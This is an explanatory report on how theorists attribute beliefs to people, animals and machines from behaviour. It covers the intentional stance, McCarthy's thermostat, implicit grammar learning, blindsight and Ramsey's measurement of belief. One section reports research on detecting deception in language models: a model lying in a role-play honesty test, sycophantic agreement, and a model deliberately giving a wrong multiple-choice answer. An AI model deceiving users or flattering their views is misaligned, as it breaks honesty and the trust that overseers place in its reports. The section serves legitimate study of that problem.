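# Attributing beliefs to a system from its behaviour when most of them cannot be reported

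## What it means to credit a system with beliefs it cannot report

Belief attribution means working out what a person, an animal or a machine takes to be true from what it says and does. Everybody does it, mostly without noticing. A driver who sees a pedestrian glance up the road and step off the kerb concludes that she thinks the road is clear. Philosophers, psychologists, linguists and computer scientists do it more deliberately. They want a general description of what the system believes, from which its particular statements and choices should follow. This report calls anyone who attempts such a description a "theorist", whether their evidence comes only from outside the system or partly from inside it.

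A theorist must attribute many beliefs to a person from little evidence. Someone who says she is off to the shop before it closes has stated one belief, perhaps two. To make sense of her, an observer must also credit her with believing that money will still buy bread today, that the pavement will hold her weight, and many other things she will never mention. Interviewing her would not reveal everything that guides her, because she could not report some of it even if she tried. For example, she put her words in grammatical order without being able to state the rules.

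The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true, and adds that believing a claim typically disposes one to act as if it were true. In this literature, the word does not imply faith, or the doubt that "I believe so" often signals in conversation. An expressed belief is one that the system states, assents to or plainly shows in a choice. A lie does not express a belief in what the liar says. In the encyclopedia's example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it, and her walk expresses that belief as well as a sentence would.

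### Why the description has to be finite

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of the belief that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats. Hardly anyone had thought about this before he raised it, but his readers seem to have believed it already, since they would have agreed at once and would have been astonished to see a zebra in an overcoat. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same point with the belief that Ronald McDonald was not the president of the United States.

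There is no limit to the number of such beliefs, so a theorist could never finish listing a person's beliefs one by one. The education writer Stephen Downes, discussing an argument by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, mentions the belief that there are fewer than 2,342,609 beers in the fridge. Anyone who believes that also believes, it seems, that there are fewer than 2,342,610, and so on for every larger number.

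The description must therefore be finite and still cover an unlimited number of beliefs. It can do this by combining a belief base, which is a finite set of beliefs, with a generating rule, which is a stated procedure for deriving the others from that base. Together they make up the theorist's characterisation of the system. For the fridge, a base containing "there are four beers in the fridge" and a rule that permits "fewer than *n*" for any whole number *n* above four will yield the whole infinite series. For the zebras, the base might contain "no animal living in the wild wears clothing", "zebras are animals" and "overcoats are clothing", with a rule that applies a general belief to whatever falls under it. With 200 kinds of animal and 50 garments, the theorist writes down 251 beliefs (one generalisation and 250 classifications) and can derive 10,000 more.

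A tacit belief is one that a theorist credits to a system because it follows readily from the system's base beliefs, even if the system has never considered it. It must follow readily because otherwise the theorist would credit everyone with every logical consequence of what they believe, including theorems that nobody has proved. Logicians call this absurd result logical omniscience.

The argument so far is about descriptions, because a theorist has limited time and paper. A parallel argument applies to the believer. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, observed that the brain is a gigantic but finite network of cells, yet it learns new behaviours and vocabularies almost without limit. He concluded that some generative and indefinitely extensible principles of representation must be responsible, and that a human language is the only model of such a system we have. He thought this was a good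 reason to investigate whether the brain uses a language-like code, but he did not think it settled the question, because a real pattern in someone's behaviour need not come from a matching pattern inside the head.

The same caution applies to reading the belief base as an inventory of what the system has stored, and the tacit beliefs as whatever it can work out when needed. Many philosophers hold a similar view about people. In one version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person believes something if and only if she has an internal representation of it that plays a belief-like role in her thinking. Presumably nobody carried a representation of unclothed zebras, so defenders of the view say that the brain stores some beliefs and readily derives the rest. According to Downes, Schwitzgebel objects that this division has no practical importance, fits no ordinary pattern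 of attribution and has no empirical support. If he is right, this is an objection to a theory of storage. It is a much weaker objection to a theorist who uses the base only to write the description down and would accept a different base that generated the same beliefs.

### Three reasons why a belief goes unreported

The least troubling reason for a system not to have reported a belief is that it has never considered the matter. Asking is then usually enough to get an immediate answer. The only difficulties are that there are too many questions to ask, and that asking may prompt a person to form a view she didn't already have.

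Other beliefs go unreported because they are unconscious, meaning that the person cannot report them even when asked. They differ from beliefs that a person simply isn't thinking about. Someone who knows that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey seldom thinks about it, but she can report the belief on request. Philosophers call a belief of that sort "standing" and contrast it with an "occurrent" belief, which is at the front of the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* illustrates unconscious attitudes with Freud's theory, which, if it is even roughly right, implies that people have desires they could never become aware of without a therapist's help. The same article notes that other people are sometimes better placed than we are to recognise our attitudes, especially when recognising them would embarrass or pain us. A person asked about such an attitude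 may sincerely deny having it, which is a bigger problem for the theorist than getting no answer.

Finally, the information may be in a form that the system cannot put into words. The standard example is grammar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that if speaking a language requires knowing its grammar, this knowledge cannot be conscious, or linguistics would be much easier than it is. Theorists use the term "tacit knowledge" for information that explains a performance but that the performer cannot state. Even if a speaker became aware of her grammar, she would still need a linguist's vocabulary to report it. Philosophers dispute whether such information amounts to belief, and some class it as subdoxastic, meaning that it helps to produce beliefs without being one.

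Animals and simple machines are the extreme case. They have no words, so any sentence stating their beliefs is the theorist's own. Fluent speakers have a milder form of this problem. Dennett imagines a customer who orders some baked beans and hears the waiter reply, "Yes sir. How many?" He thinks ordinary conversation similarly pushes people to state precisely convictions that were vague before they spoke. If so, a sincere report can be more definite than the belief behind it.

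The philosopher D. H. Mellor distinguished believing something from consciously assenting to it. A belief, in his account, is a state that combines with desires to produce action, whether or not the believer is aware of it. To assent is to believe that one has the belief. Someone who has a belief but doesn't believe that she has it will act on it without reporting it. She may also be wrong about what she believes, and sincerely assent to something she does not believe. Assent is therefore good but indirect evidence of a belief, because it is first evidence of what the system believes about its own beliefs. A system with no beliefs about its own beliefs cannot assent to anything, even if it has many beliefs about the world.

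### The intentional stance

Dennett's way of crediting a system with beliefs when reports are scarce is to start from what it ought to believe. He calls this strategy the intentional stance, and *True Believers* gives a simple first version of it. The theorist decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. The theorist then predicts that the system will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

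Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, one predicts what an object will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or a battery. The intentional stance is for systems whose design is too complicated, or too little known, for either method to be practical.

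Dennett's working rule is to attribute to a system all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. If others saw a man standing by, awake and sighted, while someone loaded a gun, he will have trouble persuading anyone that he did not know it was loaded. The rule attributes that belief to him whatever he says. Dennett concedes that the rule attributes somewhat too many beliefs, since people forget things, and that it misses false beliefs, each of which needs its own explanation. For example, a man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool does so partly because he rightly believes that he seems to see one.

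A theorist can make the strategy fit almost anything. Dennett's example is a lectern, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that already, so it adds no predictive power. His earlier definition, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), covered any system whose behaviour one can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. By 1981 he required the strategy to predict the system's behaviour "reliably and voluminously". Whether a system that meets this standard really has the beliefs is a separate dispute.

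### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy separated the question of whether ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate from the question of whether it is useful, which critics of machine belief tend to confuse. The ascription is legitimate if it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. A legitimate ascription can still be of little use, because its usefulness depends on whether it helps anyone understand how the machine is built, explain or predict what it does, or repair or improve it.

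McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the temperature is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the temperature is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He credits it with only three possible beliefs, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. With a setting of 20 degrees, it believes at 19 that the room is too cold and signals the furnace accordingly. It has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heat is on. Nor does it believe that it believes the room is too hot, so on Mellor's account it can never assent to what it believes. It can believe the room is too cold without having a concept of coldness, because the structure of the sentence belongs, as *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* puts it, to "our language, not its".

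McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly being provocative. But he found some use in doing so, because thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms while the three beliefs stay the same across all of them. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he compared calling a thermostat intentional to including 1 in the number system, since starting with 2 might impress a sceptic more but would make the theory worse.

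A set of standards keeps the ascription from being arbitrary. McCarthy writes *B(s, p)* to mean that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. He despaired of finding a general definition of *B* that would work for every machine in every world. He instead proposed a second-order definition, β(*W, M, B*), which states when a given *B* is a good account of the beliefs of machine *M* in world *W*. An account is good if it agrees with our ideas of what the machine would believe, even if those beliefs are false. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* says that a good account includes the sufficiently obvious consequences of the beliefs it ascribes. It lets beliefs change in reasonable ways, through inference, observation or communication, and keeps them as consistent as possible. It makes the machine's behaviour somewhat rational given its goals, and it counts the machine's assertions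 among its beliefs unless the theorist has reason to think it is lying. McCarthy prefers the account that ascribes fewer beliefs when two accounts explain the same behaviour and internal changes, so he would ascribe none to a stone.

The requirement to ascribe few beliefs is hard to reconcile with the requirement to include their obvious consequences, since a person's beliefs have unlimited obvious consequences. A theorist can address this by keeping the belief base small and letting the rule derive many further beliefs from it. This amends McCarthy's criterion, which counts all ascribed beliefs alike, but it seems to preserve the criterion's purpose.

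McCarthy thought that ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, and most useful for those whose structure we know very incompletely. He starts with the case that seems hardest for his view, a program whose complete listing is available. In principle, one could simulate the program without mentioning beliefs, but McCarthy found six reasons to mention them. An observer usually cannot see the program's current state directly, and what she can find out about it may be easiest to express as beliefs and goals. A simulation might run a billion times too slowly, or need facts about the environment that nobody has. Ascribed beliefs can support general statements about behaviour that no finite number of simulations would establish. They may also be easier to understand than the listing. They are likely to be close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with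 debugging, and they may be the best way to say how one program differs from another.

All six reasons stem from limited knowledge, and they carry more weight the less the theorist knows about the inside of the system. Without the program listing, the theorist cannot even simulate it. McCarthy's example is a time-sharing system (a program that divides one computer among many users) that refuses to run someone's job. The system may believe that the user has just had his turn, that he has used up his quota, or that his program needs an unavailable resource. One can often test each of these hypotheses with surprisingly little understanding of how the system works inside.

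He gave a more ordinary example from his own central heating. The upstairs of his house was too hot, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was. In fact, the downstairs controller had tried to shut off the flow but could not, because a valve had stuck. Both belief hypotheses were wrong, but they were definite enough to check and rule out.

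### Belief and knowledge

McCarthy switches between "believes" and "knows", as most people do, but "knows" is the stronger claim. Knowledge must at least be true belief, and most philosophers also require that the believer was not right by luck. Suppose that a thermostat's sensor jams at 20 degrees and the room happens to be at 20. Under McCarthy's scheme the thermostat still believes that the room is OK, and the belief is true, but it does not know this, because it would have registered the same thing in a freezing room. McCarthy also describes a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He is willing to say that it knows the room is too cold, even though it can no longer do anything about it, and that seems fair if its sensor works. Besides characterising a system's beliefs, then, a theorist who wants to say that it knows something must check that the belief is true and explain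 how the system came by it in a way that shows it was not right by accident. Behaviour alone will often establish neither, because a system acts on a false or lucky belief just as it acts on knowledge, at least until something goes wrong.

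## Deciding which behaviour counts as evidence of belief

A single piece of behaviour usually fits many beliefs. Augusto (2010), in *Accommodating unconscious beliefs*, compares reading a belief from an action to reading a function from its graph. Anyone with school mathematics can recognise the curve of *x*² on labelled axes, but without the axes the same line can be read in countless ways. Actions need context to be interpreted, just as the curve needs axes. A woman who strokes her cat's head probably believes that the cat likes it, but an observer can conclude this only if they already know something about cats and their owners.

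The theorist has to ask how likely the behaviour would have been without the belief. Suppose a guest who believes the soup is good will praise it nine times in ten, and a polite guest who doesn't will praise it eight times in ten. Praise then multiplies the odds that the guest believes the soup is good by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If guests who didn't believe the soup was good praised it only one time in ten, praise would multiply the odds by nine.

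### What each kind of behaviour shows

Statements are the best evidence of exactly what a system believes, because an action is usually consistent with more than one belief. But people lie about their beliefs and are sometimes wrong about them. Augusto adds that people state their beliefs explicitly only in special circumstances.

A forced choice ("Was the light on the left or the right? Guess if you have to") can reveal information that people would not volunteer. It also gets answers from people who have no belief, so the theorist needs enough answers to compare with chance. Someone who says "left" whenever she is unsure will score well when the light is on the left, even if she has no information about where it was.

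Bets can show how strongly someone believes something. A person who will pay at most £6 for a ticket worth £10 if it rains apparently gives rain a probability of about 0.6. This inference fails if they dislike risk, enjoy gambling, or suspect that the seller has seen the forecast.

Actions are often harder to fake than words because they require some effort or sacrifice. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, describes someone who sincerely defends an anti-racist opinion but whose behaviour is best explained by a racist belief. That behaviour is not conclusive evidence of the racist belief, because actions also depend on habits and wants. For example, a man may glance at his bare wrist out of habit without believing that he is wearing a watch.

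Errors can be better evidence than successes, because fewer hypotheses predict them. A child who says "went" may have copied an adult, but one who says "goed" probably has not and seems to be applying a rule for the past tense. Some errors are only slips, though, so recurring ones count for more.

Surprise can reveal an expectation in a creature without words. Developmental psychologists show infants an apparently impossible event, such as one solid object passing through another, and time how long they look at it. Longer looking suggests that the infants expected something else, but they may just find the scene more interesting. Bodily signs are harder to interpret. Augusto discusses people with prosopagnosia, who cannot recognise faces but whose skin conductance changes when they see certain faces. He hypothesises that an unconscious belief accompanies the response. A theorist could also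 say that the face is familiar to some part of the visual system but the person has no belief about it.

New information can separate explanations that fit the original behaviour equally well. A dog that whines to go out as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may have meant to mislead its owner or may have learned that whining opens the door. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, a learned response is the more likely explanation. But new information can also change the belief being studied. A person who gives a different answer when the questioner raises an eyebrow may have changed her mind, or may only be trying to please him.

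### Learning a grammar without being able to state it

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber introduced an experiment that seems to show people using information they cannot report. The experimenter writes a finite-state grammar, a set of rules for which letters may come next at each point in a string. Participants memorise strings that follow the rules, without being told that there are any. The experimenter then tells them that rules exist and asks them to sort new strings by whether they follow the rules, which half of them do. According to a teaching page from Emory University, most people sort 70–80% correctly, when guessing would give 50%, and people who deliberately look for the rules generally do worse. Participants usually cannot state the rules, and many say they are guessing.

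The scores are too high to be explained by guessing. On a test of 50 strings, a person who guessed would get 35 or more right about once in 300 attempts. But *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning* points out that 50% may be the wrong baseline, because the grammatical strings might look more regular even to someone who had never seen the training set. If untrained people scored 58% on average, each would have about a 6% chance of reaching 35. Testing an untrained group on the same strings would provide the right baseline.

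*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) made the more serious objection that experimenters had often asked participants about the wrong information, or had not asked sensitively enough. A toy grammar shows how the first mistake can happen. Suppose every legal string starts with M, continues with one or more Vs and ends with X. A participant who remembers only the letter pairs MV, VV and VX will accept MVVVVX and reject MXV, because she has never seen MX or XV. She has sorted both strings correctly without knowing the rule. She can't state the rule if the experimenter asks for it, but she might easily have listed the pairs she remembered.

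Experiments support this explanation. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, tested whether participants could recognise letter pairs, and found that this explicit knowledge appeared to be enough to explain their performance on a standard grammar test. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, also found that people's judgements of isolated parts of strings could explain how they classified whole strings.

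One objection is that a general question at the end is less sensitive than a sorting test. Weak information can affect the score dozens of times during sorting, but participants have only one opportunity to report it when questioned, and they may not think a faint hunch is worth mentioning.

One reply from defenders of implicit learning is to compare people whose explicit memory differs. In *Intact Implicit Learning in Schizophrenia*, patients did worse than healthy participants on tests of episodic and working memory but learned the grammar about as well. This counts against the idea that sorting depends on ordinary deliberate recall, though remembering a few letter pairs may be less demanding than the memory tests. Another reply is to accept that a good enough question can draw the information out, and ask whether participants know they have it. Someone who sorts well but sincerely says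 she is guessing has information without believing that she has it, which is the gap Mellor described between believing and assenting.

The neuroscientist Paul Reber (2013), who is not the Reber of the original experiment, traces the long dispute partly to the impossibility of proving a negative. A participant's failure to report something cannot show that a better question would also have failed to elicit it. The results still justify crediting participants with information about parts of strings, but not with the experimenter's grammar. Crediting them with the grammar would require strings that separate the two hypotheses, such as VVX in the toy example, which breaks the rule but contains only familiar pairs.

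### Blindsight

Damage to the primary visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of the visual field. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues described a patient with such damage, D.B., who said he saw nothing there. When they made him guess, he did far better than chance at pointing towards lights in the blind area and telling an X from an O. He was surprised to learn how well he had done.

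Critics replied that light might have scattered into the part of D.B.'s eye that still served normal vision, or that he had faint vision and was reluctant to call it seeing, which is the sensitivity objection again. If scattered light was helping him, it should also have helped him detect lights that fell on his natural blind spot, where the eye has no receptors, but he failed to detect those.

Drayson says the performance of people with blindsight seems best explained by attributing information that conflicts with their reports. She distinguishes attributing content to the person from attributing it to a part of the person, such as the visual system. These patients typically use the information only when prompted to guess, and don't draw on it when planning what to do. That seems a good reason to attribute the information to the visual system and to be more cautious about attributing a belief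 to the patient.

### Wrong reasons, sincerely given

People can also report a choice accurately and be wrong about what caused it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave the best-known evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, people who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across a set of such cues, the frequency of the answers the cues were meant to prompt rose from 10% to 20%. Participants gave other explanations, for instance that Tide was the best-known brand.

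Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their behaviour from general ideas about what would be a sensible cause, much as an onlooker would. A shopper who says she chose a pair of stockings because it was softer may therefore be wrong about why she chose it but still believe it was softer. The pair's position may even have influenced her choice by producing that belief, if shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and favoured the last pair. A theorist can treat her report as evidence that she believed the pair was softer and discard her causal explanation.

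### When a language model may not mean what it says

When a person makes two conflicting statements, their actions can help show which one they believe. Smith and colleagues point out that a language model in ordinary conversation has no actions besides its utterances, so if it contradicts itself, nothing else in the conversation shows which statement it believes. Models that run code or use other software provide more evidence.

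Role-play makes it harder to decide which behaviour counts as evidence of belief. MASK, a test of model honesty, includes a scenario in which the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents and has to answer the President's question about a breach. When Smith and colleagues gave this scenario to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, it told the President that the documents were safe and described its own rigid posture and racing pulse. By MASK's standard, the answer was dishonest because it contradicted facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in the situation, because it seemed to be writing fiction. When they told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

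A different prompt had a more lasting effect. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt had really changed Gemini's belief about its identity. Prompts such as "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect, which counts against the explanation that Gemini was merely obeying an instruction. But the evidence still consists mostly of what the model says, and a model that believed it was Qwen might be hard to distinguish from one with a very persistent policy of saying so.

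Restricting the form of an answer can also mislead. Smith and colleagues discuss a multiple-choice question about viruses in which the user says that a correct answer will help him make a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. The model Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan. The letter was not evidence that the model believed the answer, and it was poor evidence that the model intended to deceive him, since it immediately told him what it was doing.

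Models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. If a model would endorse either side of a question depending on which one the user favoured, its agreement has a likelihood ratio close to one and is almost no evidence of what it believes. A theorist can easily check for this by giving the model the opposite opinion in a new conversation. The wording of a question can also influence the answer. Smith and colleagues asked models whether the MASK prompts looked like real ones, then worried that the question suggested they were artificial. So they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the writer of each prompt probably had. It often guessed an AI safety researcher for MASK prompts, but seldom for prompts from real users. They think that asking a model the same question in several phrasings is often enough to establish what it believes, but not when it may be maintaining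 a lie.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats everything a chatbot says as a move in a game of make-believe, and connects the study of chatbots with the way people learn from scientific instruments. On that view no chatbot statement is sincere, but a theorist could still interpret the statements as evidence, as an engineer interprets the readings on a dial.

### Which entity holds the belief?

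Suppose a model says one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another. This is a contradiction only if both statements come from the same believer. Candidates for the believer include the trained weights (the numbers that training sets and every conversation uses), a single conversation, and a persona (a stable character that the model adopts).

David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, and that these have "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are real beliefs. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), he is looking for an entity that does the processing, lasts through the conversation, has coherent apparent beliefs and desires, has the beliefs it appears to have, and forms a single system. He rejects the model itself because it is an abstract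 function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. He rejects the hardware because one conversation may pass through servers in several states, while each server handles many conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares his virtual entities to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasting although no single computer contains it.

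Chalmers holds that the same "thread" continues when a company switches to another model halfway through a conversation, while Beckmann and Butlin think that a new mind takes over. In their example, a model writes a second line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it". Internal evidence suggests that it has settled on "rabbit" before it starts the line. A replacement model would receive the words so far but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". If belief-like states are lost in the same way, the theorist should not assume that the second model has the ones the first model had.

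Beckmann and Butlin add two views based on personas. On the instance-persona view, a new mind begins when a conversation moves from one persona to another. On the model-persona view, one mind is present wherever the same model adopts the same persona. They support the second view with the case of a user who grows attached to "Aura", a character that claims to be conscious. The user loses the account and coaxes Aura back in a new conversation, and it is natural to say that this is the same Aura. But if two users convincingly tell Aura incompatible news, the same mind seems to believe both stories. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this would be a strange sort of mind, and they do not reject either persona view in favour of their version of the single-conversation view.

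Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates and calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against him in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. A theorist can start attributing beliefs before this dispute is settled. When a user tells the system something new, it seems sensible to attribute the resulting belief only to that conversation, and to pool answers across conversations only where they agree. The theorist can measure how much pooling reduces predictive accuracy.

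### Recording the evidence

A record of behaviour should let another theorist reinterpret it without having to trust the first theorist's interpretation. Four entries address most of the problems in the cases above.

1. Write down the exact question or task, including the order of the options and any restriction on the answer. "Reply with one letter" belongs in the record as much as the letter does.

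2. Describe the context. For a person, this includes what she had just seen and who was asking. For a language model, keep the whole conversation and any hidden instructions, together with the model version and the persona it seemed to have adopted, so that someone with a different view of who the believer is can regroup the answers.

3. Note what the system stood to gain or lose by answering truly, as far as anyone knows. Then estimate how likely the same answer would have been if it had believed the opposite.

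4. List the answers it did not give, and separate those it passed over from those it had no chance to give. A participant who never mentions letter pairs may not know them, or the experimenter may have asked only about rules.

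## Separating what a system believes from what it wants

A woman leaving for work picks up an umbrella. Presumably she wants to stay dry and thinks it might rain, but she would do the same if she wanted to get soaked and thought that umbrellas attract rain. Because her action depends on her beliefs and desires together, a theorist who is wrong about what she wants can usually still explain the action by attributing the wrong beliefs to her as well.

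### One choice fits many beliefs

Let *p* be her degree of belief that it will rain, from 0 (certain it won't) to 1 (certain it will). Let *L* be how much she would mind getting wet and *c* how much she minds carrying the umbrella, both in pounds. If the umbrella would keep her completely dry, leaving it at home has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and taking it costs *c* whatever the weather. She takes it when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*.

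Suppose she would pay £1 to avoid carrying the umbrella. She will take it if she gives rain a 10% chance and would pay £20 to avoid a soaking, since 0.1 × £20 is £2. She will also take it at 25% and £8, or at 80% and £2.50. Her choice rules out only the combinations whose product is £1 or less, such as 10% and £5. It does not show that she thinks rain is likely, because someone in an expensive suit may carry an umbrella even if they think rain is unlikely.

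Varying the cost helps a little. If she would accept a cost of £2 but no more, the theorist knows that *p* × *L* is £2. But all three combinations above still fit, and trying other prices will not distinguish between them, because every such choice depends only on the product.

The theorist needs a choice that changes one quantity without the other. When it is already pouring, she is almost certain of rain, so the most she will pay for an umbrella is *L*. If that is £8, her degree of belief on the earlier day was 2/8, or 0.25. A bet should give the same degree of belief, with her paying at most £2.50 for a ticket worth £10 if it rains. A fairground game in which a coin toss decides whether a bucket of water tips over her should give the same *L*. If she would pay up to £4 to be excused, half of *L* is £4, so *L* is again £8.

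Each of these choices requires a new assumption. The theorist has to suppose that she minds a soaking equally on both days, that £10 is worth as much to her in the rain as in the dry, or that she thinks the coin is fair. If the three results agree, the assumptions become more credible. But the theorist would still like to check at least one assumption independently, and it is hard to see how to find out that she thinks a coin is fair without already having a way to measure her beliefs.

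### Ramsey's method

In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey found a way to measure both beliefs and desires from preferences alone. He assumed that people choose whatever has the highest expected value, given their own beliefs and desires. Some of the preferences must be between what *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* calls conditional prospects, such as "a theatre ticket if it rains, and nothing if it doesn't".

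The method starts with an ethically neutral proposition, which is one whose truth doesn't matter to the person for its own sake. The term has little to do with morality. For most people, "this coin will land heads" is ethically neutral, but "my team will win" is not, because they care whether their team wins even when no prize depends on it.

The theorist then looks for a neutral proposition that the woman believes to degree one half. She prefers a theatre ticket to nothing, so the theorist offers her a choice between "theatre if heads, nothing if tails" and "nothing if heads, theatre if tails". If she doesn't mind which she gets, she must think heads and tails equally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives the algebra. Write *b* for her degree of belief in heads, and *t* and *n* for the values of the ticket and of nothing. Her indifference means that

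*bt* + (1 − *b*)*n* = *bn* + (1 − *b*)*t*,

which simplifies to (2*b* − 1)(*t* − *n*) = 0. Since *t* and *n* differ, *b* must be 0.5. The theorist has measured a belief without knowing how much she likes the theatre, only that she likes it better than nothing. This would not work if she enjoyed seeing heads come up, because a ticket with heads would then be worth more to her than a ticket with tails, and the terms would not cancel.

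We can now use the coin to measure her desires. Let the value of nothing be 0 and the value of the theatre ticket be 100. If she is indifferent between a dinner and a coin toss for the theatre ticket or nothing, the dinner is worth 50. If she is indifferent between a cinema ticket and a coin toss for the dinner or nothing, the cinema ticket is worth 25. The 0 and 100 are arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on the Celsius scale, but her preferences determine the midpoints.

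The theorist measures her belief about rain last, by offering her "theatre if it rains, nothing otherwise" and finding a certain prize that she values equally. If that prize is the cinema ticket, then 25 = 100*p*, where *p* is her degree of belief in rain, so *p* = 0.25. More generally, if she is indifferent between a certain prize worth *y* and a gamble that pays *x* if a proposition is true and *z* if it is false, her degree of belief in the proposition is (*y* − *z*)/(*x* − *z*).

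The method needs a subject who understands conditional offers and believes the theorist will honour them, so it already assumes some beliefs. It also needs a suitable neutral proposition, and philosophers have often doubted that any exist. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* proves a similar theorem without them.

### What a representation theorem leaves open

Ramsey's method works only if the person's preferences fit together in the right way. A representation theorem states conditions under which they do. A typical condition is transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers the theatre to dinner and dinner to the cinema also prefers the theatre to the cinema. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011) summarises the usual result, which is that preferences meeting the conditions match the expected-utility ranking given by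 one probability function and one utility function. Both functions are unique, apart from the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale.

The functions are unique only among descriptions that combine belief and desire by expected utility. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that, without this restriction, the same preferences are compatible with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. For example, suppose the woman believes in rain to degree 0.0625 and in no rain to degree 0.5625, and weights each outcome by the square root of her degree of belief. The weights are 0.25 and 0.75, so she makes exactly the choices described above, although her degrees of belief add up to only 0.625.

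One could reply that this is the same psychology in different units. The draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* builds on Zynda's point to work out when two representations mean the same thing. It concludes that some do, but that others are psychologically different even though they determine the same preferences.

Values that change with the weather are a more troubling case. Suppose the woman thinks rain has a 50% chance, but any prize is worth only a third as much to her when it rains. The theatre in the rain counts for 0.5 × 1/3 and the theatre in the dry for 0.5, a ratio of one to three. Someone who gives rain a 25% chance and values prizes equally in all weathers has the same ratio, so the two will accept the same bets. Meacham and Weisberg note that the standard theorems assume values do not vary in this way, and therefore misdescribe anyone whose values do. The theorist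 might tell the two apart by asking each whether rain is less likely than not, but would then be using more evidence than their choices.

Even a unique representation need not describe what is going on in someone's head. Meacham and Weisberg compare such a representation to describing a cash machine as a tireless bank teller. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. The theorem would still assign him his old beliefs. Someone who thinks that beliefs are simply whatever makes sense of a person's choices will deny that this could happen. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this denial rests on an assumption about how belief relates to preference that the theorem does not supply.

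They also argue that real people do not meet the conditions. Many of us would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although the saving is the same. A theorist could define "degree of belief" as whatever the theorem assigns, but then most people would have no degrees of belief in that sense. Elliott tries to make the approach less idealised in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*. Ramsey himself had replaced his psychological reading of probability in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, where he treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

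### When the system may be irrational

A theorist who doesn't assume that the system chooses well has to infer three things from its behaviour: what it believes, what it wants, and how well it acts on them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how difficult this is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy (a rule for what to do in every situation). The planner contains all the agent's biases and limitations, which in a person include false beliefs.

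Even if an observer knows a system's whole policy, so that further observation cannot help, any reward function is compatible with its behaviour, because the planner might ignore rewards and produce the same policy regardless. The person carrying an umbrella might want only something unrelated to staying dry and be very bad at pursuing it.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any such program must contain enough information to generate the policy, and some absurd explanations need only a few more lines, which makes them close to the shortest possible. One gives the agent no desires and a planner that simply outputs the policy. Another gives it a reward of 1 for whatever it does and a planner that maximises immediate reward.

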